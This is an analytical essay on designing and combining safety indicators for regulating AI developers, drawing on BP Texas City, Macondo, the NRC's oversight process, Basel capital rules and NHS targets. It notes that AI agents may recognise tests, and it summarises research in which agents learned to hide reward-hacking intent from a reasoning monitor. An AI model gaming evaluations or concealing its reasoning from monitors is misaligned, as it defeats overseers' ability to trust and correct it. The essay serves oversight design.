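In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed workers. Hopkins describes what BP had been measuring, drawing on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and a panel led by James Baker. The refinery's recorded injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in 2004 it fell so much that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people died at the site that year, two of them in process accidents, but the official injury rate excludes deaths. Meanwhile, annual leaks and spills rose from 399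 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

The injury rate was a poor measure of explosion risk because most workplace injuries come from hazards such as falls and vehicles. BP nevertheless used recorded injuries as the safety measure for the workforce's bonus. Safety determined 10% of that bonus and cost cutting determined 50%. Senior managers' contracts covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but no measure of process safety.

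The Baker panel partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators. Hopkins argues that the injury rate was a poor guide because it measured the wrong hazard, not because it lagged. The panel itself recommended another lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries.

The leak count was a lagging indicator too, and it showed a clear deterioration. Suppose two counts, x₁ and x₂, cover equal amounts of activity, and the events are independent. A simple test of whether the change could be due to chance is

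z = (x₂ − x₁) / √(x₁ + x₂)

A z value above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. For the leaks at Texas City, z is 208/√1006, or about 6.6.

An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by pairing its safeguards against loss of control with the number of complaints about offensive answers. Even if complaints were numerous and falling, the developer would learn almost nothing from them about whether its agents stay within their permissions.

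### Four tiers and a dispute over terms

After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) help write a standard containing both kinds of indicator. API published that standard, RP 754, in April 2010. *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (Keim, 2012) describes its four tiers as running from the most lagging to the most leading. The gas thresholds in the table below come from Hopkins's *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, and the last column adapts the tiers to the invented AI developer.

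| Tier | At a refinery | At the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leak with serious consequences, or above a high threshold (500 kg for flammable gas) | An agent does serious damage in real use, or staff struggle to stop it |
| 2 | A lesser leak (50 kg for flammable gas) | An agent completes an unauthorised action but does little or no damage |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, such as a pressure relief valve opening | A permission check or a monitor blocks an agent's attempt |
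| 4 | The state of safety management, such as training completed on time | Monitoring share, halt time in drills, overdue findings |

API standardised the definitions of Tiers 1 and 2 so that companies could publicly report and compare their rates of events per 200,000 hours worked. By 2012, companies with 91% of US refining capacity had reported their 2011 data to API. The second edition of API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016), since replaced, kept the four tiers. Companies choose their own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4 because plants differ in their hazards and safeguards. This flexibility has a drawback for a regulator, since a company can choose indicators on which it already does well.

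Hopkins's main objection is that nobody uses "leading" and "lagging" consistently. He finds three types of indicator in HSE's guide:

| Type | Example | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | Inputs versus outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures found by that activity | Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
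| C. Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail when needed | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins concludes that the labels "leading" and "lagging" matter little. Where failures in use are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate, a company should measure and reduce that rate. Otherwise it should trace the chain of causes back only as far as the nearest events it can count.

Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, sorts the replies that *Safety Science* published. Some contributors defended the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about its meaning, while others wanted to discuss matters they considered more pressing, such as how organisations learn. Keim accepts that the labels are secondary and treats the tiers as a continuum. The conference paper *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* defends a firm boundary. It argues that a near miss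 is a lagging indicator because it is a failed barrier, and that companies undervalue lagging indicators.

Mazri rejects the distinction between leading and lagging indicators as a scientific classification but sees an advantage in HSE's pairs. A long chain of events may separate a management activity from a major accident, which makes any link between them hard to establish. Tying both indicators to one control shortens the chain, so people can state the link and criticise it. However, the pairs leave out how controls interact.

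A regulator looking for gaming can accept most of Hopkins's objection and still pair indicators. One measure in each pair must be closer to the harm, and the two must be vulnerable to different kinds of manipulation. Staged tests of AI agents are type B, the type whose classification as leading or lagging is disputed. Their results can be false if an agent recognizes that it is being tested, so the regulator should treat test violations as a leading indicator and check them against violations in real use.

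### Pairs for the invented developer

Of the six indicators in the example, only the incident rate counts failures in real use. Pairing it with each of the other five would reveal little, because the incident rate can change for many reasons. A regulator following HSE's method would instead search the incident records for failures of each safeguard.

| Leading indicator | Lagging partner | Divergence |
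|---|---|---|
| Task score | What agents have managed to do in real incidents | An agent does something that the tests had indicated it could not do |
| Test violations | Incident rate for the kinds of action that the tests cover | Test violations halve within a year, but the incident rate does not fall |
| Monitoring share | Share of incidents first found by someone other than the developer's monitors | The monitoring share rises, but outsiders still find as large a share of incidents |
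| Halt time | Time taken to halt agents in real incidents | Real halts take more than twice as long as drills |
| Overdue findings | Incidents involving a weakness the developer already knew about | Overdue findings fall, but these incidents do not |

The numbers are illustrative. The regulator should set the actual ones in advance, along with the time allowed for an improvement to take effect, so that a developer can't keep asking for another year.

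If tests indicated that a model could not copy itself to another computer, and an agent using that model later does so, that one case is enough to cast doubt on the task score. The other pairs of indicators can be compared only after enough incidents have occurred.

Monitoring share shows why the regulator should choose each partner carefully. Suppose agents commit 10 unauthorised actions per million agent-hours, and the monitors catch everything in the activity they watch. If the developer raises the monitoring share from 50% to 80%, the recorded incident rate rises from 5 to 8, although the agents behave no worse. If the recorded rate stays at 5, either the true rate has fallen to 6.25 or the developer has added monitoring mainly where little goes wrong, so a steady recorded rate could be more suspicious than a rising one.

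The manipulation routes identified earlier also show which pairs would help. If a model recognises a test or was trained on the test material, this can distort the count of test violations without changing the incident rate, so comparing the two can expose both problems. The comparison can't expose a narrow definition of "unauthorised" or the blind spots of a shared AI judge, because these affect both figures. Monitoring share and the overall incident rate are a worse pair, because both routes that distort the monitoring share (keeping selective records and adding harmless agents) also distort the incident rate.

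Some of the partner indicators in the table still depend on the developer's own incident records. Direct reports from customers would help here too, especially if they included when an agent entered their systems and when it stopped.

### Counting events that come before the harm

When the harm is loss of control, the regulator can't rely on counting cases after they happen. The lagging indicator in a pair therefore has to count precursor events, which are smaller failures that could lead to the harm.

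Offshore drilling has a milder version of this problem. Hopkins, writing for the inquiry into the 2010 Macondo blowout, cites a count of 39 blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico over 15 years. At fewer than three a year, blowouts are too rare to be a useful indicator. He suggests counting kicks, in which oil or gas pushes into the well and can cause a blowout if the crew doesn't control it. Kicks are more common, relatively unambiguous and hard to hide.

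A useful precursor has to be an event that can lead to the accident, as well as one that happens often. Gas routinely escapes when crews drill through shale, and hydraulic hoses often leak oil, but Hopkins rejects both as indicators because neither leads to a blowout. In the AI example, an agent that logs in with a password nobody gave it is acting outside people's control in a small way, which usually isn't true of an agent that makes an arithmetic mistake.

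A taxonomy by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, could help a regulator grade such events. It classifies scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

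Only deviations could be both common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate. Recording how severe each one was and how long it lasted would make the count more useful. If the total fell but a growing share of deviations took hours to stop, the regulator would have reason to worry.

Some wells are much more likely to kick than others, so Hopkins also suggests adjusting the count using an index that sorts wells into five levels of complexity. A regulator could similarly report separate incident rates for agents with different levels of access. Suppose high-access agents cause 10 incidents in a million hours. If the developer adds nine million incident-free hours from low-access agents, the overall rate falls from 10 to 1 per million hours, but the rate for high-access agents stays at 10.

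Response times in real incidents are another kind of lagging data. On the night of the blowout, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig took about 40 minutes to recognise a kick. Just over a month earlier, another kick had gone unnoticed for 33 minutes. BP and the rig's operator, Transocean, ran unannounced tests, perhaps weekly, to see how quickly crews recognised a simulated kick. Comparing the 33 minutes with the times from those tests would have been an early check on whether the tests were realistic. For AI agents, the time taken to halt an agent in drills can likewise be compared with the time taken in real incidents.

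### How many runs a low rate requires

Even precursor events may be too rare to observe. Suppose evaluators run an agent n times and see no unauthorised action. If the true rate is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is close to

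p = 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event's true rate is about 3/n after n runs without an event. After 300 such runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, so a developer whose agents carry out a million similar tasks a year could have 10,000 events. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without an event. If one event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluators need roughly 47,000 runs in total to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

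These figures are minimums. If 300 runs consist of 30 situations repeated ten times each, they may provide little more information than 30 runs, which would give a bound of nearly 10%. If the monitors detect only a fraction d of unauthorised actions, the bound becomes 3/(nd), so a monitor that misses half of them doubles the number of runs required. And if the model recognises the runs as tests, no number of them can establish an upper bound on its rate of unauthorised actions in real use.

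When events do occur, the regulator can estimate their rate, but often only roughly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that unsanctioned actions had occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. This interval accounts only for chance, not for any difference between those runs and ordinary use.

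If evaluators made another 122 runs after a developer improved its safeguards, the count would have to fall from 10 to 2 before they could confidently rule out chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate, they would need about 535 runs in each round.

Before treating a flat incident rate as evidence against a leading indicator, a regulator should check whether the data could have shown an improvement. If a small developer's incidents fall from 8 to 4 in a year, z is only −1.2, which is hard to distinguish from chance, whereas a fall from 100 to 50 gives −4.1. Without this check, the regulator would wrongly suspect small developers more often.

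Hopkins observes that a rate can be meaningful for a whole industry even when each site has too few events to calculate one. A regulator could likewise combine incident data from several small developers. This would show whether a leading indicator works in general, but not which developer had gamed it.

### Whether leading indicators predict incidents

Divergence is informative only if an honest improvement in the leading indicator normally reduces failures. The evidence for this in process safety is limited. According to Mazri, RP 754's tiers assume a statistical relationship between many small events and a few serious ones. Researchers originally looked for this relationship in workplace injuries, and nobody has shown that it holds for process accidents. *Process Safety Metrics*, training material from the industry body CCPS, teaches companies to test their own Tier 3 and 4 indicators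 for "leading value".

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) simulates three invented healthcare organisations that start with 4, 10 and 22 AI agents and operate for six months without central oversight. Its indicators include the share of agents without an active owner and the share operating outside their approved configuration. The paper correlates each indicator with the incident rate one month later.

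| Simulated organisation | Agents at the start | Correlation with next month's incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 0.42 to 0.43 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| Large | 22 | −0.47 to −0.48 |

In the large organisation, a worse indicator was followed by fewer incidents the next month. Prakash and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which the incident rate levels off while the indicators keep worsening. They conclude that thresholds may have to depend on the number of agents.

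The simulation can't show that these indicators predict incidents in real hospitals, because its event rates are assumptions that haven't been calibrated against real data. Each run also has only six monthly readings, so at most five pairs of consecutive months. If ownership and configuration deteriorate steadily, the sign of the correlation may depend mainly on whether incidents are rising or falling over the same months. The result is still a useful warning against applying one threshold to developers of very different sizes.

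A real test would record the leading indicators for many AI systems before deployment and count incidents afterwards. Under the usual assumptions, the test would need about 20 systems for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. It would also have to continue after regulators began using the indicators, because developers might then game them.

If a regulator intervenes whenever a leading indicator looks bad, it may prevent the incidents that the indicator correctly predicted. The correlation between the indicator and incidents would then weaken even though the indicator works. Researchers would need a record of each intervention and its date to distinguish systems that the regulator had made safer from systems that the indicator had wrongly flagged.

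## Turning several indicators into one decision

A regulator with six indicators still has to make a single decision, such as whether the hypothetical developer may give its agents wider access. It can average the six values, require all or most of them to pass, or judge the profile as a whole. The choice affects how much the developer has to falsify. In the earlier example, falsifying all six indicators took two manipulation routes, or four once an outside team timed the drills and customers reported incidents directly. Under some decision rules, the developer can succeed with fewer routes.

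| Rule | Gaming it invites | Routes needed at first | Routes needed with outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Improving the cheapest indicator until it makes up for the rest | One, if the shortfall is small | One, if the shortfall is small |
| All six must pass | Getting each value just past its threshold; lobbying for looser thresholds | Two | Four |
| Four of six must pass | Neglecting the two hardest indicators | One | Two |
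| Judgment | Explaining away each bad value | No fixed number | No fixed number |

The counts assume that, without gaming, the developer would fail every indicator. If the developer needs only four passes, selective record-keeping alone can produce them, because it distorts four of the original six indicators.

### A weighted average and the cheapest indicator

Suppose the regulator scores each indicator from 0 to 100, weights them equally and sets the pass mark at an average of 70. The developer scores 65 on all six. Its managers postpone the deadlines for fixing security problems, which raises the score for overdue findings to 95. The average rises to 70 and the developer passes, although nothing has become safer.

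Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, provide the standard economic model of this behaviour. An agent (here a person or company, not an AI program) divides its effort among several tasks. It bears a cost C that depends on the effort t₁, t₂ and so on, and it receives a reward of αᵢ for each unit of measured performance on task i. If performance equals effort plus noise, the agent adds effort to each task until

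αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ

At that point, the burden of the last unit of effort equals its reward. In a weighted average, the weights serve as the rewards. If effort is interchangeable, so that an hour is equally burdensome on any task, the agent spends its extra hours wherever they raise the average most.

The model also covers work that nobody can measure. Suppose the regulator can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best reward for task 1 is then

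α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly the cost of extra work on each task rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other. The denominator lowers the reward when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the agent dislikes risk (r).

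If there is no noise, B₁ = B₂ = 1, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, the best reward is 0.5, half of what the measured task is worth. If the unmeasured task is three times as valuable (B₂ = 3), the best reward falls to −0.5. A negative reward rarely works in practice because an agent can usually lower its own score without effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward may then be zero, even when the measure is perfectly accurate. They similarly find that when a building contractor's unmeasured care is essential to the job, the customer should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

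This result depends on assuming that people do some careful work without being rewarded for it. A regulator that doubts a developer would do this has less reason to give up incentives. The paper is also theoretical, so it can show the direction of the distortion but not its size in an AI company.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote that manipulation fits the same framework. A simple version shows how. Let a genuine improvement of size g cost the developer ½k_g g², and a false one of size f cost ½k_f f². Both raise the indicator equally, so with a weight of w the developer chooses g = w/k_g and f = w/k_f. If each unit of genuine improvement is worth b to society, the weight with the greatest benefit after all costs is

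w = b / (1 + k_g/k_f)

When faking an improvement takes a ninth as much effort as making a real one, the indicator should get a tenth of the weight it would get based on importance alone. Lowering the weight reduces the effort wasted on faking, but 90% of any measured improvement is false at any weight, so changing the weight can't fix an indicator that is much easier to fake than to improve.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find, in their model, that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A developer could have one team prepare for the regulator's tests and another handle incidents, each with a protected budget. A push for better test results would then take fewer engineers away from incident response.

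### Requiring every indicator to pass

If every indicator has to pass, an excellent value on one can't compensate for a bad value on another. The price is more false alarms. Suppose each indicator has a 5% chance of failing a safe developer through noise alone, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of the six fails is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.265

The regulator would stop a safe developer about 26% of the time. If it checked every quarter and the noise was independent each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 71%.

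To bring the overall rate back to 5%, the regulator has to reduce each indicator's false alarm rate to about 0.85%, the value of a that solves 1 − (1 − a)⁶ = 0.05. If the noise is normally distributed, this moves the threshold from 1.64 to 2.39 standard deviations beyond a safe developer's typical value, and the looser threshold misses more real problems. The last column below gives the chance that an indicator fails a developer whose true value on it is three standard deviations worse than a safe developer's.

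| Number of indicators | False alarms at 5% each | Rate per indicator for 5% overall | Threshold in standard deviations | Chance of catching the bad value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.64 | 91% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 1.96 | 85% |
| 6 | 26% | 0.85% | 2.39 | 73% |
| 12 | 46% | 0.43% | 2.63 | 64% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% | 2.80 | 58% |

Correlated errors produce fewer false alarms because the failures tend to coincide. Independent indicators give the regulator more information, but under this rule they also stop more safe developers.

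Repeating a failed measurement is often better than loosening the threshold. If the regulator keeps the 5% thresholds but acts only when an indicator fails twice in a row, it stops a safe developer about 1.5% of the time and still has an 83% chance of catching the bad value. These figures assume that the noise in the two measurements is independent. Repeating the measurement also delays the decision and shows the developer which value to work on, so the regulator should do it quickly and with new test material.

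The rule also gives developers a reason to campaign for looser thresholds, and frequent false alarms would give them a good argument.

### Requiring most indicators to pass

If four passes out of six are enough, the regulator stops a safe developer only when at least three indicators fail, which happens about 0.2% of the time with the same 5% error rate. However, a developer can neglect any two indicators completely. It could leave most of its agents unmonitored and take hours to halt one, yet still pass on the other four. The rule makes sense when the indicators are interchangeable measures of the same thing, but it is dangerous when each one represents a safeguard that the others can't replace.

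A compromise is to average related indicators and require every group to pass. With outside data, the regulator could group the task score with test violations, the monitoring share with overdue findings, and halt time with the incident rate. Three groups with a 5% error rate each would stop a safe developer 14% of the time, compared with 26% for six separate indicators. But a false gain on one indicator could make its whole group pass. If the gains were large, a developer could falsify all three groups using only test recognition and extra harmless agents, whereas falsifying all six indicators separately would take four methods.

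### From judgment to an action matrix

Until 2000, the NRC judged reactors by a "systematic assessment of licensee performance". King (2026) recalls in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that people considered it inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency. Judgment makes gaming harder because a company can't calculate exactly how much it would gain by reporting a false value. But the company can argue that each bad value is a special case, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether the regulator was persuaded by evidence or gave in to pressure.

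The replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, combines findings from the NRC's inspections with nearly 20 performance indicators that reactor owners report. They cover seven areas called cornerstones, such as preventing accidents, controlling them and protecting workers from radiation. This description comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2011), which had a seat on the panel that evaluated the pilot.

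Each indicator and finding gets a colour, starting with Green for very low safety significance and moving through White, Yellow and Red as significance increases. For example, the NRC's indicator for emergency drills turns White below 90% and Yellow below 70%. An "action matrix" then converts the colours into one of five columns, each of which prescribes a response, from ordinary inspections in column 1 to a shutdown order in column 5. Officials can depart from the prescribed response, but the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) requires the executive director to approve every departure and inform the commissioners.

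The manual also has two rules that would be useful to a regulator of AI. When an indicator and an inspection finding have the same underlying cause, they count only once. Inspectors remove the event from the indicator and check whether the indicator would still be White. The NRC deals with overlap by tracing causes instead of estimating correlations. However, it doesn't apply the rule between two indicators, so a single equipment failure can turn both White.

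The other rule prevents an owner from escaping the consequences just by waiting for an indicator to recover. An indicator can return to Green because old events have dropped out of the period it covers, or because engineers have changed the plant's risk model. Since 2023, the original colour has continued to count until inspectors are satisfied that the owner has dealt with the problem.

### Pressure on the definitions

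Some indicators are defined in ways that owners could game. The industry's guide, NEI 99-02, long defined an unplanned power change as one that exceeded 20% of full power and began less than 72 hours after the discovery of a problem. An owner could keep a reduction out of the count by waiting three days, though this is not evidence that any particular plant did so.

Pressure on how the NRC classifies causes is better documented. Inspectors used to assign each finding one of 23 contributing causes, and six findings with the same cause within 12 months counted as a "theme". Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, reports that as a plant approached this threshold, inspectors and plant staff spent more effort on choosing the cause. Gavrilas describes this as a burden and doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, but a plant's owner would clearly benefit if the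 sixth finding were assigned a different cause.

The number of themes depended heavily on the threshold. According to Gavrilas, plants exceeded the thresholds for themes 18 times between 2015 and the review, counting both individual causes and broader areas. The original threshold of four findings would have produced 89 themes, half of which would have lasted only one assessment period. These themes had some predictive value, since plants that reached a threshold were at least twice as likely as others to show declining performance within a year.

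In January 2026 the commissioners replaced the 23 causes with three broad areas. This leaves less room for relabelling, but gives owners less information about what to fix. A theme now requires 20 findings in human performance or 12 in identifying and resolving problems. In the same decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the commissioners told staff to reconsider the thresholds.

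### The matrix after the 2026 changes

The commissioners changed the combination rule at the same time, and the manual of May 2026 put the change into effect.

| Inputs | Column before | Column now |
|---|---|---|
| One or two White in a performance area | 2 | 2 |
| Three or more White in a performance area | 3 | 2 |
| One Yellow | 3 | 3 |
| Several Yellow, or one Red | 4 | 4 |

White inspection findings that the owner identified first no longer count in the matrix, although inspectors still check the repairs. This is meant to encourage owners to look for problems. Gavrilas estimates that owners could claim credit for about 20% of White findings from the previous decade, but warns of disputes over who deserves credit and acknowledges that the change could mask declining performance. Owners now have a reason to argue over what counts as "licensee-identified", and the commissioners instructed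 staff to define the term clearly.

Several White inputs together used to move a plant into column 3. Now a plant with five stays in column 2 with plants that have one, so an owner that already has one White faces a weaker penalty for the next. There is still some penalty, because the standard column 2 inspection expands when there are several White findings. The staff's main defence of the change is that no plant had reached column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015. That could mean the old rule was unnecessary or that it led owners to work to avoid a third White, and the record doesn't show which.

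The matrix also does little to distinguish between plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category in 2025 and the other five were in the second. Real improvement explains at least some of this. King reports that accident precursors fell by about 60% over 25 years and that emergency shutdowns roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings worse than Green per year has been 70% lower since 2015 than before, but part of that decline came from the NRC re-evaluating its security thresholds.

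The balance between the owners' figures and the NRC's own observations is also changing. Staff first planned to design better indicators and then cut inspections in the areas those indicators covered. They abandoned the wholesale redesign after industry representatives said the NRC already had access to enough plant data. King instead proposed changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38% when combined with others already approved. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* reported that the commission had approved significant revisions while keeping at least two resident inspectors at every reactor.

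Inspections make gaming harder because the owner doesn't write their results. If inspectors see less, a false indicator is more likely to go unnoticed, even though the matrix stays the same. One NRC commissioner, voting on the earlier package, wrote that the agency must understand the cumulative effects of its changes.

Some indicators may stop counting toward the decision or be dropped entirely. Geary (2025), in *Summary of the Performance Indicator Public Workshop Held on June 5, 2025*, records a staff idea that some indicators could guide inspections without moving a plant between columns. Plants would then have less incentive to game them, but a bad value would also have weaker consequences. NEI (2026), the industry's trade body, has argued for eliminating the indicator that counts unplanned shutdowns with complications.

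### Two capital rules for the same bank

Banking is a test of how companies respond when they have to satisfy two indicators at once. The international Basel III standards require a bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, to be at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets. Safe assets such as government bonds may have a weight of zero, while many business loans are weighted at 100%. Large banks can estimate some of the weights with their own models.

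That freedom encourages gaming. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied German banks and found that loans assessed with the banks' own models had lower risk weights but higher default rates than other loans. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about the risk.

*Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2014) presents the leverage ratio as a simple backstop that requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. A bank can't lower this requirement by understating its risk weights, but the ratio gives it no reason to prefer safe assets.

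The two minimums meet at an average risk weight of 3%/6%, or 50%. Consider a bank with $100 billion of exposures and an average weight of 30%. The risk-weighted rule requires $1.8 billion of capital and the leverage ratio requires $3 billion, so the leverage ratio is the binding rule. The bank can replace safe assets with riskier ones until the average weight reaches 50% without needing any more capital. Beyond that point the risk-weighted rule takes over, so the second requirement limits the shift without preventing it. (Additional buffers change these figures for many banks.)

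Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, compared large US banks subject to a new leverage rule with banks that were not, and found that the affected banks moved into riskier, higher-yielding securities. The shift began at about the time regulators finalised the rule in 2014, years before it took effect. The affected banks' overall risk did not rise, apparently because they also had more capital. In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) similarly found that European banks bound by the ratio took somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it.

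Some banks also reduced their exposures briefly around reporting dates, which made their leverage ratios look better than they were during the rest of the quarter. In 2018 the Basel Committee called this unacceptable. Averaging daily values makes a good figure on one day much less useful to a bank, and an AI regulator could average the monitoring share in the same way.

The banking evidence supports requiring both indicators to pass, provided each covers what the other misses. It also suggests the regulator should watch which requirement binds, since companies will look for ways around that one first. In November 2025, US regulators loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks, arguing that it should be a backstop and not regularly the binding rule.

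### Ensembles of reward models

Machine learning researchers tested combination rules directly in 2023, on models much weaker than today's. A reward model predicts how much people would like an answer, and developers use its score to train a language model. If training pushes the score too far, the answers score higher but get worse. An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that a bad answer won't score highly on all of them.

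*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of combining scores from ensembles of five reward models that differ only in their random starting points: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger model stood in for human opinion and provided "true" scores for comparison. Taking the lowest score resembles requiring every indicator to pass.

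In one set of experiments, the language model wrote many answers and the ensemble selected the best. With 25% of the preference labels corrupted to imitate human error, the two cautious rules practically eliminated the decline in true quality and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving far from the original model prevented it. But the "true" score came from another model, so the experiments could not detect errors that this model shared with the ensemble.

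*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) looked for such errors by comparing ensembles whose members had separate initial training with ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate initial training helped more, but neither eliminated gaming. On a helpfulness task, for example, the language model learned to write too many answers as lists, and every reward model in the ensemble gave lists high scores. Neither the average nor the lowest score can correct an error that all members share. Using reward models from several companies would probably help less than their number suggests, since the 2026 studies of AI judges found many shared errors even across model families.

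In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) estimated the point beyond which a higher score from each reward model no longer meant better answers, and trained the language model not to go past it. They found that this point depended on how the reward models were correlated. With enough outcome data, a regulator could similarly find the level at which each indicator stops being informative and give no credit for improvements beyond it.

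*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem. The researchers trained AI agents on programming tasks where they could cheat to pass the tests. A second model read the agents' written reasoning and was good at detecting the cheating. When the researchers added its verdict to the reward, strong training taught the agents to keep cheating but hide their intention in the reasoning. The agents then passed both the tests and the second model's check, so even a rule that required both would have approved the cheating.

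## Making the choice of measurement unpredictable

Unless the regulator relies on judgment, a developer that knows the decision rule can work out the easiest way to pass. The regulator can take away some of that knowledge by waiting until the developer has acted, then choosing at random which indicators or test items count.

### What a regulator can leave uncertain

| What the developer doesn't know | Example | Gaming that becomes harder | Main drawback |
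|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Evaluators draw 100 tasks from a pool of 5,000 | Training the model on the tasks that will count | Scores vary with the draw |
| Which indicators count | The regulator draws two of the six at the end of the year | Improving only the easiest indicators | The regulator can miss a fault in the other four |
| Weights | One indicator counts double, and a draw decides which | Concentrating on whichever indicator raises the total most cheaply | The developer finds it harder to plan |
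| Date | Evaluators hold a halt drill without announcing it | Rehearsing for drills | Evaluators need access at short notice |

Suppose the developer has trained its model on 500 of the 5,000 tasks. A random test of 100 would contain about ten of them, so the training could raise the score by at most about ten percentage points. If the regulator instead reused the same 100 tasks and they leaked, the whole score could be false.

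Choosing tasks at random makes scores harder to compare. If a model passes about half the tasks in the pool, its score on 100 random tasks has a standard error of five percentage points, so it could easily score 45% one year and 55% the next. Drawing 400 tasks would halve the error, and giving every developer the same tasks in each round would make scores within that round easier to compare.

Random inspection dates also have a drawback. People who know that an inspection is coming often check their own work carefully and fix the problems they find, and a regulator that never announces inspections loses this benefit. To keep it, the regulator could announce a full review every year and hold a few unannounced drills in between.

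### From Bentham to hospital targets

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of making the choice of measurement unpredictable to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote about civil service examinations in 1830. He argued that if learners can't know which part of a subject the examiners will test, skill becomes "of equal necessity in relation to every part".

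Bevan and Hood (2004) applied this idea to England's National Health Service in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*. Critics wanted the government to publish every target, and the formula for combining them, before each financial year. Bevan and Hood compared this to posting a sign on every speed camera showing when it is on and what speed triggers it. They called for "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency".

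*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this gaming in more detail. From 2001 the government gave each health organisation a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waiting times in emergency departments. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. In the studies the paper cites, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures.

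Unpredictability would have helped with some of this. Managers can't bring in extra staff just for the measured week if they don't know which week it will be, and delaying follow-ups is risky if they might count. But an ambulance service can rewrite its records whichever dates or targets the regulator picks. To address this, Bevan and Hood recommend proper data audits and in-person visits. They cite research on nursing homes in the US and Australia, where a member of staff gave inspectors a useful tip on almost every visit. They expect randomness to reduce gaming but not end it, and they report no trial of it in hospitals.

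Publishing a metric's weights can encourage gaming even when the reported figures are accurate. Ederer and colleagues give the example of the U.S. News rankings of American law schools, in which job placement counted for 20% and selectivity for 25%. Law schools created jobs for their own graduates and cut full-time places to raise the median test score of admitted students. U.S. News eventually signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

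### A lottery between two payment rules

Ederer and colleagues examine whether hiding the weights is worthwhile. They start from the multitask model in the previous section and add the assumption that only the agent (again a person or company) knows which task it finds easier.

There are two tasks. The agent puts effort e₁ into task 1 and e₂ into task 2, and its cost is one of

c₁ = ½(e₁ + λe₂)²  if task 1 is cheaper for it

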